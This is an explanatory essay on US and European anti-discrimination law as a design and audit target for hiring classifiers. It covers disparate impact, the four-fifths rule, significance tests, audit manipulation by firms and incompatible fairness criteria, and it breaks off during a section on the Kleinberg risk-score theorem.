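# Anti-discrimination law as a design target for training and auditing classifiers

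## What discrimination law asks of a decision, and how a classifier makes one

Anti-discrimination law limits when employers, lenders, insurers and public bodies may treat people differently based on protected attributes, such as race or sex. Statutes list these attributes, and courts apply tests to decide whether a given decision was unlawful. A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as job applicants an employer will interview and those it will not. Computer scientists and software vendors have turned parts of the legal tests into numerical criteria. They build classifiers to meet these criteria, and auditors check finished classifiers against them.

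### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Developers most often borrow their test from US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse to hire, dismiss or otherwise disadvantage people because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Treating someone differently because of a protected attribute is called disparate treatment. An employer who discards applications from women commits disparate treatment and cannot defend it as a business necessity.

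Disparate impact is a different wrong, in which a neutral practice falls harder on a protected group without adequate justification. The idea entered US law through the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power employed 95 people at its generating station in Draper, North Carolina, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company openly confined Black workers to its Labor Department, where every job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the other four departments. Since 1955 it had required a high-school diploma of anyone starting in those other departments, and in 1965 it extended the requirement to workers who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees. That September it began letting existing staff without a diploma transfer if they passed a general intelligence test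 and a test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

These rules applied to everyone, and the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind them, but their effects differed sharply by race. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery that included the same two tests. Neither set of figures came from Duke Power's own applicants, but the Court treated the gap as traceable to race because Black workers in the state had long received an inferior education in segregated schools.

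The Court ruled against the company. It held that good intent does not save a test that works as a "built-in headwind" for minority groups and is unrelated to the ability to do the job. The employer had to prove business necessity, and Duke Power could not. It had adopted both requirements without studying whether they predicted performance. A vice president testified that the company had relied on a general judgement that they would improve the workforce. Meanwhile, employees who had never met either requirement continued to do their jobs well and win promotion. The Court added that Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job or oblige an employer to prefer the less qualified, but it does require a test to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

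Disparate treatment and disparate impact reflect two views of what makes discrimination wrong. Disparate treatment fits the anticlassification view, which holds that sorting people by race or sex is itself wrong. Disparate impact fits the antisubordination view, which holds that practices that keep a disadvantaged group disadvantaged are wrong, whatever their form. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an early analysis of data mining under Title VII, describes the tension between these views. They conflict when someone proposes considering race in order to reduce a racial disparity.

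### The three steps of a US employment case

*Griggs* put the burden of justification on the employer. In 1989 the Supreme Court eased that burden in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, holding that the employer need only produce some evidence of a business reason and that the worker must then persuade the court that the reason fails. Congress undid that change in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote the order of proof into the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that calls the EEOC's guidelines on the subject unconstitutional, still sets out the same order of proof, in three steps.

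A case begins when the person complaining identifies a particular employment practice and shows statistically that it causes a disparity between groups. Lawyers call this showing a prima facie case if it is strong enough to require an answer. Under the statute, each practice needs a separate showing unless the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", in which case the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A program that blends dozens of inputs into one score seems a good candidate for this treatment, though Congress wrote the exception long before employers used such programs.

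The employer may then raise the business-necessity defence by showing that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII defines neither phrase. For a personnel test, employers usually rely on a validation study, which checks whether people who score higher also do better at the work.

If the defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The U.S. Supreme Court described this in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as an available practice that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* reports that few plaintiffs have won this way. One likely reason is that someone outside the firm has to describe a hiring procedure the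 firm never tried and show that it would have worked as well.

A disparity, then, does not by itself break US law. It obliges the employer to explain, and the explanation may be good enough.

European law makes a similar distinction under other names. In *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024) compare direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on a protected ground, to disparate treatment. They compare indirect discrimination to disparate impact but warn that the two are not identical. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot objectively justify it. Intent is irrelevant here too, so a company is responsible even if it did not know what its software was doing. The EU directives protect age, disability, gender, religion or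 belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation in employment, but only gender and racial or ethnic origin in access to goods and services.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

Duke Power's managers chose their rule's two inputs and its cut-off on a hunch. A modern classifier also has inputs and a cut-off, but the rule connecting them comes from data.

The developer starts with records of past cases. Each record holds features, the facts available at the time of the decision (education, work history, answers to a questionnaire), and a label, the outcome the developer wants to predict. In hiring, the label might be whether the person was still employed after two years, a sales figure, or a supervisor's rating. A training procedure then adjusts the model so that its predictions match the recorded labels as closely as possible. Given a new applicant's features, the model produces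 a score, often an estimate of the probability that the applicant will have the outcome.

To turn scores into decisions, someone can choose a threshold and let applicants above it through. If scores are distributed differently in two groups, moving the threshold changes how the groups fare relative to each other, so two employers can buy the same model and end up with different disparities. Raghavan and Kim add that many employers do not apply a strict threshold. Some rank applicants and interview down the list until they make an offer, and others give the score to a recruiter who weighs it with other information.

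Most of the arithmetic from here on uses an invented example. An employer screens 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified, meaning they would do the job well, and in group B, 300 are. The screener selects 500 people from A, of whom 400 are qualified, and 300 from B, of whom 240 are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
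| Qualified and rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 400 | 640 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Five rates describe what happened, and they differ mainly in what goes on the bottom of the fraction.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | qualified ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
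| True-positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ qualified | 400/500 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ unqualified | 100/500 = 20% | 60/700 = 8.6% |
| Precision | qualified and selected ÷ selected | 400/500 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 1,680 out of 2,000, or 84%.

Whether this screener is fair depends on which row one reads. Qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in either group, and selected applicants from either group are equally likely to be qualified. But applicants from A are selected far more often than applicants from B, and unqualified applicants from A are more than twice as likely to be selected as unqualified applicants from B. The selection rates equal the base rates here because, within each group, the screener wrongly selects as many applicants as it wrongly rejects,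 which is not true of most real classifiers.

### Two sources of disparity

A classifier can select 50% of one group and 30% of another even when the protected attribute is left out of its features. *Stretching Human Laws* (Harned and Wallach, 2022) points out that blinding a system to race seems to comply with Title VII but need not reduce bias, because machine learning is good at finding proxies, which are inputs that are not protected attributes but correlate with one closely enough to stand in for it. *From Algorithmic Discrimination to Algorithmic Fairness*, by the legal scholar Hacker, separates two explanations for the remaining disparity, which call for different remedies.

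A classifier can discriminate because its training data is biased. Hacker's example is a UK medical school whose admissions program used the records of previously successful candidates. For social and historical reasons, those candidates had been mainly white men, and the program continued to favour white men. The bias can come from who appears in the records or from how they are labelled. Arrest records overstate crime in the neighbourhoods that police patrol most heavily, and medical records understate illness among people who have trouble getting to a doctor. A supervisor's ratings are also biased if the supervisor rated one group unfairly low.

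Label bias is hard to detect because the same biased labels are used to train the model and to test it. Suppose that 400 people in group B were qualified, but past supervisors had recorded a quarter of them as failures. The records would then show 300 qualified people, as in the table, and the measured true-positive rate would be 80% for both groups. The real rate for B would be between 60% and 75%, depending on how many of the 60 selected people recorded as unqualified were in fact qualified. Selection rates would still be 50% and 30%, because computing them doesn't require labels. Raghavan and Kim find many faults with comparing selection rates, but they count it in the method's favour that it can catch a disparity that measures based on biased labels would miss.

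The other explanation is that an accurate input acts as a proxy. Hacker imagines an employer for whom distance from home to work predicts job performance, in a city where the people who live furthest out mostly belong to an ethnic minority. Even with accurate records and fair supervisors, a model that uses distance will select fewer people from the minority. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe a similar real case that did not involve AI. A Dutch life insurer set premiums partly by postcode, because postcode indicates income and people with higher incomes live longer. In the Netherlands, low income also correlates with an immigrant background, so customers with that background paid more on average. The Dutch equality body found no direct discrimination, because the insurer had asked for postcodes, not ethnicity, and it accepted the insurer's justification for the indirect effect.

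Addressing the two sources has opposite effects on accuracy. Hacker argues that repairing biased data generally raises accuracy, because the model learns to predict the outcome the employer cares about instead of a distorted record of it. This gain appears only when the model is scored against correct labels; the better model would look worse if it were scored against the old ones. Removing an accurate proxy lowers accuracy because the model loses true information. That loss may be small if other inputs carry the same information, but then the disparity will not shrink much either.

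Experiments suggest that label bias and proxies do the most damage together. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven datasets, five tabular and two of medical images, and added bias to the training data in controlled amounts. They created underrepresentation by deleting members of the disadvantaged group, up to the whole group, and label bias by switching a chosen share of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable. To measure the strength of the proxies, they trained a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They then strengthened or weakened the proxies by adding or removing features that helped predict the attribute. Underrepresentation mattered less than the literature usually assumes, while the combination of label bias and proxies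 could be far worse.

A plausible mechanism is that proxies let a model identify members of group B. Without that ability, it could not reproduce a prejudice against them, however skewed the labels. Still, the bias in these experiments was artificial. The team added no bias to its test data, but the original labels came from widely used datasets on matters such as reoffending and credit, and may already have been biased.

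The difference between the two sources can decide a dispute. An organisation that relies on an accurate proxy can justify it by its predictive value. An organisation whose model was trained on biased labels can offer what looks like the same evidence, because the model predicts those labels well. Hacker worries that the burden of proving the model wrong then falls on the rejected person, who seldom has access to the data or the program. In *Griggs*, Duke Power lost because it had no study linking its tests to job performance. A trained classifier comes with a measured link to some recorded outcome, so the dispute is instead about whether that outcome was worth predicting and whether it was recorded fairly.

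### From a legal test to a design target

Courts apply the three steps to decisions that an employer has already made. The evidence is a list of real applicants and what happened to them, and it doesn't show how the rejected applicants would have performed. In the running example, the employer will eventually learn that 400 of its 500 recruits from A and 240 of its 300 from B were good. It will never learn that it also turned away 100 qualified people from A and 60 from B, because they went to work somewhere else. The employer can therefore calculate selection rates and precision, but not base rates, true-positive rates or false-positive rates. This is one reason the statistical showing in a lawsuit compares selection rates.

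A developer, by contrast, can calculate all five rates before anybody uses the model, because every record in the training data has a label. But the developer has no data on future applicants. The people who apply next year in Atlanta may not resemble the people in the records from New York, and a model that treats two groups evenly on one set of data can fail to do so on another.

Developers make a legal test a design target when they take a test that courts apply to past decisions and set it as a goal before building the model. Raghavan and Kim describe this as a change of instruction. Ordinary training looks for the model that predicts most accurately on the data, while training with a target looks for the most accurate model among those that also keep the gap in selection rates within a limit, typically the 0.8 ratio that US agencies use as a rule of thumb. Commercial vendors often use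 a cruder method, in which they build a model, compare selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute most to any large difference, and rebuild until the model passes. Hacker wants European regulators to make a similar shift from liability after the event to prevention.

Defending a prima facie case costs money, and a firm may avoid one if its model passes the statistical test a court would probably use. But the statistical showing is only the first step of a disparate-impact case, and it does not measure whether a selection method works. A screener that picked applicants at random would, apart from chance variation, select equal shares of A and B and meet the target while predicting nothing. A developer who adopts a ratio of selection rates as the goal is using the test for when an employer must justify its method, but leaving out the business-necessity defence and the search for a less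 discriminatory alternative.

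## The four-fifths rule as a measurement

Developers take the 0.8 ratio from the four-fifths rule, which US agencies use to decide which employers deserve a closer look. To apply the rule, an employer works out each group's selection rate and compares it with that of the group that did best:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, the agencies' term for disparate impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) reprints the agencies' example, in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian figure indicates adverse impact. The screener in the running example selects 50% of group A and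 30% of group B, so its ratio is 0.6 and it fails the rule.

### Where the number came from

Watkins and Chen traced the rule to guidance from California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1972. They found no official reason for choosing four-fifths, only an anecdote in a practitioners' handbook. According to the anecdote, the people drafting the guidance wanted a statistical test but knew that the commission's consultants could not run one. One camp favoured 70% and another 90%, so they compromised on 80%.

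By 1974 the federal office that policed government contractors was using the ratio as a trigger for further scrutiny. In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice included it in their joint Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC then had as many as 80,000 investigations a year, by one estimate, and needed a quick way to choose among them. In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies said the rule "is not intended as a legal definition".

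Under the Guidelines, employers have to validate a selection method only if it has an adverse impact, and such a method counts as discriminatory if they haven't validated it. Validation studies are complex and expensive, so employers still had good reason to keep their selection-rate ratios above the 0.8 threshold.

The Guidelines, which the EEOC (2024) publishes among its regulations, allow exceptions in both directions. A gap too small to break the rule can still be adverse impact if it is significant in "both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not be adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive made the applicant pool unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results over a longer period, or another employer's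 results with the same method in similar circumstances. If an employer kept no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the gap between its workforce and the local labour market.

The agencies also look first at the result of the whole hiring process, which they call the "bottom line". If it shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine the separate stages. They could therefore overlook a classifier that screens applications with a selection-rate ratio of 0.6 if later interviews offset the disparity.

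The Guidelines cover only employment decisions and only race, sex and ethnic group, and they explicitly exclude age and disability. The EEOC may soon rescind them. It put the rescission on its agenda for the coming year, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

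### How courts have used it

Courts have generally declined to treat the threshold as law. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court noted that the rule had drawn technical criticism and "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Raghavan and Kim collect appeals-court rulings to the same effect and conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact.

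A low ratio can establish a prima facie case, but courts have often refused to rely on ratios from small samples. A ratio above 0.8 does not clear the employer. Watkins and Chen cite *EEOC v. Schuster Co.* (2021), in which the employer's figures satisfied the rule but the federal court held that other statistical tests were enough to establish a prima facie case.

Judges prefer those other tests because they want to know whether the employer's practice caused the gap or whether it could have arisen by chance, and they cannot determine this from the ratio. According to Raghavan and Kim, the EEOC repeated in *Title VII and AI* (2023), its guidance on selection software, that the ratio is no substitute for a test of statistical significance.

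### Small samples and large ones

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. A common version for two groups is the two-proportion z statistic, which divides the gap in selection rates by the variation one would expect from chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. By the usual 5% standard, a gap is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Courts have often used the chi-squared test, whose statistic for two groups is z squared, and Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly and suits small samples better.

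Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 10 applicants of each sex and the other has 100. The table adds a third firm with 1,000.

| Applicants of each sex | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 5.2 |

All three firms fail the four-fifths rule by the same margin, but only the largest has a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Raghavan and Kim correctly call the disparity at the middle firm clearly more meaningful than the one at the smallest, but the middle firm's gap is still not statistically significant at the 5% level, because chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten.

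The smallest firm could not have passed, because it hired five people from ten men and ten women, and five jobs cannot be split more evenly than three and two. Hiring one more woman and one fewer man would have produced the same ratio, with men as the disadvantaged group. Luck matters at the middle firm too. If an employer with 100 applicants of each sex gave everyone the same 25% chance, more than a third of its hiring rounds would still break the rule for one sex or the other.

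Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because their results depend heavily on sample size. Suppose the middle firm's underlying selection rates are 30% for men and 20% for women. With 100 applicants of each sex each year, the z test would miss this difference in nearly two years out of three. But a platform with 100,000 applicants in each group would get a z of 4.5 from selection rates of 50% and 49%, a difference few people would take to court. Different tests can also give conflicting results. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, which Watkins and Chen cite, one expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other used the chi-squared test and found one.

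Courts weigh the size of a gap together with its statistical significance, without a fixed formula. They sometimes use the four-fifths ratio as one measure of size.

### The same gap at different cut-offs

The ratio is an awkward measure of a disparity's size because it depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer fails with a ratio of 0.75, while the second passes with 0.81.

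Suppose each employer had 1,000 applicants from each group. With equal hiring rates, the first employer would have hired five more Black applicants and the second 170 more. The z statistics would be 0.9 and 9.8, so chance could easily explain the gap at the first employer, which fails the rule, but not the gap at the second, which passes. The second employer looks even worse if one compares rejection rates, since it rejected 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants. Watkins and Chen point out that the formula's result depends on which outcome counts as positive.

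A classifier that produces scores has no single ratio at all. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average is 60 in group A and 55 in group B. The employer can choose any of these cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 93% | 84% | 9 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 84% | 69% | 15 | 0.82 |
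| 55 | 69% | 50% | 19 | 0.72 |
| 60 | 50% | 31% | 19 | 0.62 |
| 70 | 16% | 7% | 9 | 0.42 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 2 | 0.27 |

The vendor can truthfully report that this model passed the four-fifths rule at a cut-off of 50, but a customer who uses 70 will get a ratio of 0.42 from the same scores. Raghavan and Kim also warn about employers who set a generous cut-off and then let the rankings influence later decisions. If a recruiter works down the list from the top and stops at around 70, the screening stage still passes the rule, but the disparity reappears at the next stage.

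### From screening statistic to training objective

These faults matter less when a person examines the case before drawing a conclusion. Raghavan and Kim mainly argue that the ratio plays a different role when a developer makes it an objective. Industrial psychologists have long checked the ratio before putting a test into use, but they weighed the result against the test's validity and other needs of the job, then decided whether to change the test. Some training methods now enforce the ratio automatically, which fixes the trade-off in advance. The developer may never find out which alternatives the program rejected. The program may also rely heavily on, say, where applicants went to school, unless someone has ruled that out.

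An automatic method will also accept any way of reaching 0.8, because the ratio doesn't depend on who was qualified. In the running example, the employer could pass by selecting 100 more people from group B. These could be the 60 qualified applicants it had wrongly rejected and 40 others, or 100 people drawn at random from the 700 rejected, of whom about nine would be qualified. The employer could also pass by rejecting 125 of the 500 people it had selected from group A, which would help nobody in group B.

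The developer might not need to change the model, because it chooses the data on which to measure the ratio before deployment. Raghavan and Kim describe how a firm could add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to its test data. If the developer in the running example added 250 qualified people from group B, the screener would select 80% of them, or 200. Group B's selection rate on the test data would rise to 500 out of 1,250, or 40%, and the ratio would rise to 0.8. Selection rates among real applicants would not change. If the standard counted only statistically significant gaps, the firm could test on a smaller dataset, where gaps seldom reach significance.

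Raghavan and Kim doubt that it is practical for a regulator to hold the test data instead, because the data must contain exactly the inputs that the model uses. Testing a model that scores video interviews requires videos, and testing one that scores a questionnaire requires answers to that questionnaire, so the regulator would have to collect new data for every product.

After deployment, the ratio still depends on who applies. Suppose the employer's reputation discouraged 250 people in group B from applying, all of whom it would have rejected. It would then select 300 out of 750, or 40%, and would pass because it had discouraged applicants. An employer that recruited widely in group B could lower its ratio by attracting more applicants whom it then rejected. The Guidelines allow for both situations, but a formula in a training program does not.

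Some products have no applicants to count. Raghavan and Kim give the example of a tool that searches a platform's profiles and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. The firm could compare those ten with everyone on the platform, with people in the same industry, or with people who have the right qualifications, and could pick whichever gives the best ratio.

### One step taken for the whole

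Watkins and Chen think the confusion began when computer scientists called the ratio "disparate impact", which is a legal term. They trace the formula to *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, a 2015 paper by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues. It defines a dataset as having "disparate impact" if the favourable rate for the minority group is at most 0.8 times the rate for the majority. In law, a court finds disparate impact only after all three steps of a case. The ratio is one optional way to begin the first step, which requires someone to choose the right population for comparison and a suitable test.

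The formula also changed which groups are compared. The agencies compare each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, while the 2015 definition compares the minority's rate with the majority's. Suppose women are a minority of applicants and an employer selects 60% of them and 40% of men. The ratio for men under the Guidelines is 0.67, which indicates adverse impact, but the ratio under the formula is 1.5, which does not.

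Reducing everyone to two groups hides more. In the agencies' example, suppose the minority applicants were half Black, a quarter Hispanic, and a quarter American Indian. The combined minority selection rate would be 48.75%, or 0.81 times the white rate, which would hide the shortfall for American Indians.

Watkins and Chen looked at seven ready-made software toolkits for measuring bias in models and found that six suggested the 80% threshold. Aequitas applied it to false-positive rates and other measures unrelated to the Guidelines. The hiring-software firm pymetrics described 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" in documentation for its Audit-AI toolkit. A commercial monitor for mortgage lending also used the threshold, although the federal fair-lending regulations do not mention it.

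They are right about the law but have less evidence of harm. They count more than 600,000 downloads of these toolkits as of February 2022, but about 390,000 of those were for Microsoft's Fairlearn, the one toolkit they praise for suggesting no threshold. They acknowledge that they have no data on how the other toolkits affected anyone. They also concede that it is hard to show that the 2015 paper caused the toolkits' choices, and that the paper describes its use of the four-fifths values as a notational convenience only.

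### The case for the ratio, and what to add to it

An investigator can calculate the ratio by hand from four numbers, as California's consultants needed to, and an employer can check it every month at almost no cost. It also requires no outcome labels, so an auditor can calculate it for real applicants, and biased labels cannot distort it.

Raghavan and Kim also make a moral argument for comparing selection rates, which is that it requires employers to explain existing differences between groups that outcome-based measures take as given. The pressure to pass can also lead firms to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

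They would therefore keep comparing selection rates in any audit and add three measures that a developer can calculate before deployment, while every record still has a label. Predictive validity is how well the model's predictions match the outcomes at the cut-off the employer will use. Differential validity is the same calculation done separately for each group, since a model can select two groups at equal rates and still be much worse at picking the right people from one of them. Subgroup calibration checks whether the same score means the same thing in each group. If 70% of the people from group A with a certain score turn out well, about 70% of the people from group B with that score should too.

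They also want firms to document how they defined their labels and to check them for signs of bias. One sign is differential prediction, where the best model for one group differs greatly from the best model for another. This suggests that similar people received different labels, but the usual methods for detecting differential prediction were designed for simple linear models. Passing the audit should not protect a firm from a later lawsuit, because that would reward firms for manipulating the audit. New York City's audit law gives no such protection.

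The proposal would expose a screener that reached an impact ratio of 0.8 by selecting people at random, because its predictive validity would be poor. But the proposal only lists measures to report and sets no passing scores. The screener in the running example has a true-positive rate and a precision of 80% in both groups, so it does well on the first two measures, but its impact ratio is only 0.6. The employer and the regulator would still have to decide which of those results matters more.

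### An index that uses outcomes

Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, propose a single number that takes outcomes into account. They argue that the law accepts a disparity if it comes from an objective, job-related test, so a measure of bias should compare what each group received with what it should have received. For each group, they subtract the number of qualified people rejected from the number of unqualified people selected, and divide by the size of the group. The result equals the group's selection rate minus its base rate. Their Objective Fairness Index is the difference between two groups' results:

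index = (FP₁ − FN₁)/n₁ − (FP₂ − FN₂)/n₂

FP is the number of people wrongly selected, and FN is the number wrongly rejected. The index runs from −2 to 2, and zero means no bias. Deviations from zero of up to 0.3 in either direction are tolerated.

The index can show whether a disparity comes from the model or was already in the labels. In the running example, wrongful selections and wrongful rejections cancel out within each group, so the index is zero even though the impact ratio is 0.6. Briscoe and Gebremedhin would conclude that the disparity arose outside the screener. They also tried the index on 393,236 census records from Georgia, using a simple model that predicted who had a job. The model appeared to favour Pacific Islanders in seven of eight comparisons with other groups under the impact ratio, but to disfavour them in six of the eight under the index, because the index compares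 predictions with how many people in each group were employed.

However, the index does little to address the objections to the four-fifths rule. It is almost as insensitive to accuracy as the rule is, because wrongful rejections and wrongful selections cancel out. If an employer chose perfectly from group A, but in group B rejected all 300 qualified applicants and selected 300 unqualified ones, the index would be zero. It also doesn't account for sample size.

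The tolerance is also far too wide. If the employer chose perfectly from group A and selected nobody from group B, the index for B against A would be −0.3, at the edge of the permitted range. In a job for which only 2% of each group was qualified, excluding group B would give −0.02. Briscoe and Gebremedhin calculated the tolerance from the spread of the index over all possible combinations of right and wrong decisions. They describe it as an upper limit that users should tighten when they expect a model to do better, but they do not give a figure for hiring.

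Their own legal example is based on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because of the racial gap in the results, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city. In their simplified version, the index is −0.06 if the employer uses the exam and 0.22 if it discards it. They take the larger figure as agreement with the Court, but it is within their tolerance. As the Office of Legal Counsel notes, New Haven's offence was disparate treatment. That depended on why the city threw out the results, which a count of right and wrong decisions cannot show.

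The index also lacks the ratio's main advantages, because it requires labels and those labels have to be correct. Suppose again that 400 people in group B were qualified and past supervisors had recorded 100 of them as failures. The index for B against A would be −0.1 with correct labels, but the developer would calculate zero from the recorded ones. Once the model is in use, nobody can calculate the index for real applicants, because the rejected ones have no labels.

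## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met

The screener in the running example fails the four-fifths rule even though its true-positive rate and precision are the same in both groups. Any screener that equalizes those two measures would have the same impact ratio, 0.6, because 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. When base rates differ, a classifier that does better than chance cannot equalize every rate, so a developer has to decide which ones matter.

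### Three definitions

Let Y = 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for an unqualified one, and let Ŷ = 1 for an applicant the model selects. P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the probability of selection for a member of group A.

Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

Equalized odds means equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates, so that an applicant's chance of selection depends on being qualified and not on group:

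P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, B)

Predictive parity means equal precision, so that selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B)

The screener in the running example meets predictive parity but only half of equalized odds. Its true-positive rates match, but its false-positive rates are 20% for A and 8.6% for B. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) uses a stricter version of predictive parity that also covers the people a model rejects. The screener fails that version because 20% of the applicants it rejects from A are qualified, compared with 8.6% from B.

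### Why the rates pull apart

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked these rates in one equation, which takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose a group has n members and a base rate of p. It contains pn qualified people, of whom the model selects TPR × pn, where TPR is the true-positive rate. It also contains (1 − p)n unqualified people, of whom the model selects FPR × (1 − p)n, where FPR is the false-positive rate. If precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people for every qualified person among those selected. Therefore:

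FPR × (1 − p) = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR × p

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In the running example, precision and the true-positive rate are both 0.8 in both groups. The equation gives a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for A and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.086 for B. The employer cannot make these rates equal without changing precision or the true-positive rate in at least one group.

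A group's selection rate equals p × TPR/PPV, where p is the group's base rate, TPR is the true-positive rate, and PPV is the precision. If two groups have the same TPR and PPV, the impact ratio equals the ratio of their base rates, here 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Even a screener that made no mistakes would select 500 people from A and 300 from B and fail the four-fifths rule.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. If both groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, their selection rates differ by:

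(TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B)

A classifier can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only if the groups have equal base rates or it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the second case with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. One third of its experienced workers and one tenth of its young workers would repay on time. The bank satisfies both criteria by preselecting 30% of each group, but it does no better than chance, because it picks 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not.

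A yes-or-no decision can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity, but qualified people in the group with the higher base rate are then less likely to be selected than qualified people in the other group. The table shows two ways of changing the running example, with the rate for A listed before the rate for B.

| Screener | Impact ratio | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
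| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.60 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 8.6% | 80%, 80% |
| Also selects 80 more unqualified people from B | 0.76 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 63% |
| Drops 200 of the 500 people selected from A, at random | 1.00 | 48%, 80% | 12%, 8.6% | 80%, 80% |

The second screener meets equalized odds but still fails the four-fifths rule. Using a lower cut-off for group B can have an effect similar to hiring 80 more unqualified people, which no employer would do on purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulated score for two groups whose base rates match those of A and B. At every shared cut-off, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives. Lowering B's cut-off to 0.30 made the error rates about equal, at roughly 27% each. Chouldechova's equation then gives a precision of about 73% in A and 54%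 in B.

The impact ratio in that simulation would be about 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule. The simulated score is less accurate than the screener in the running example, and under equalized odds a less accurate model produces a smaller gap in selection rates. A developer who required both equalized odds and an impact ratio of at least 0.8 would therefore have to reject a perfect model, even though a mediocre one could pass.

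### The theorem for scores

Many classifiers give people scores and leave the decision to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for such scores:

- Calibration within groups: in either group, each score equals the share of people with that score who have the predicted outcome.
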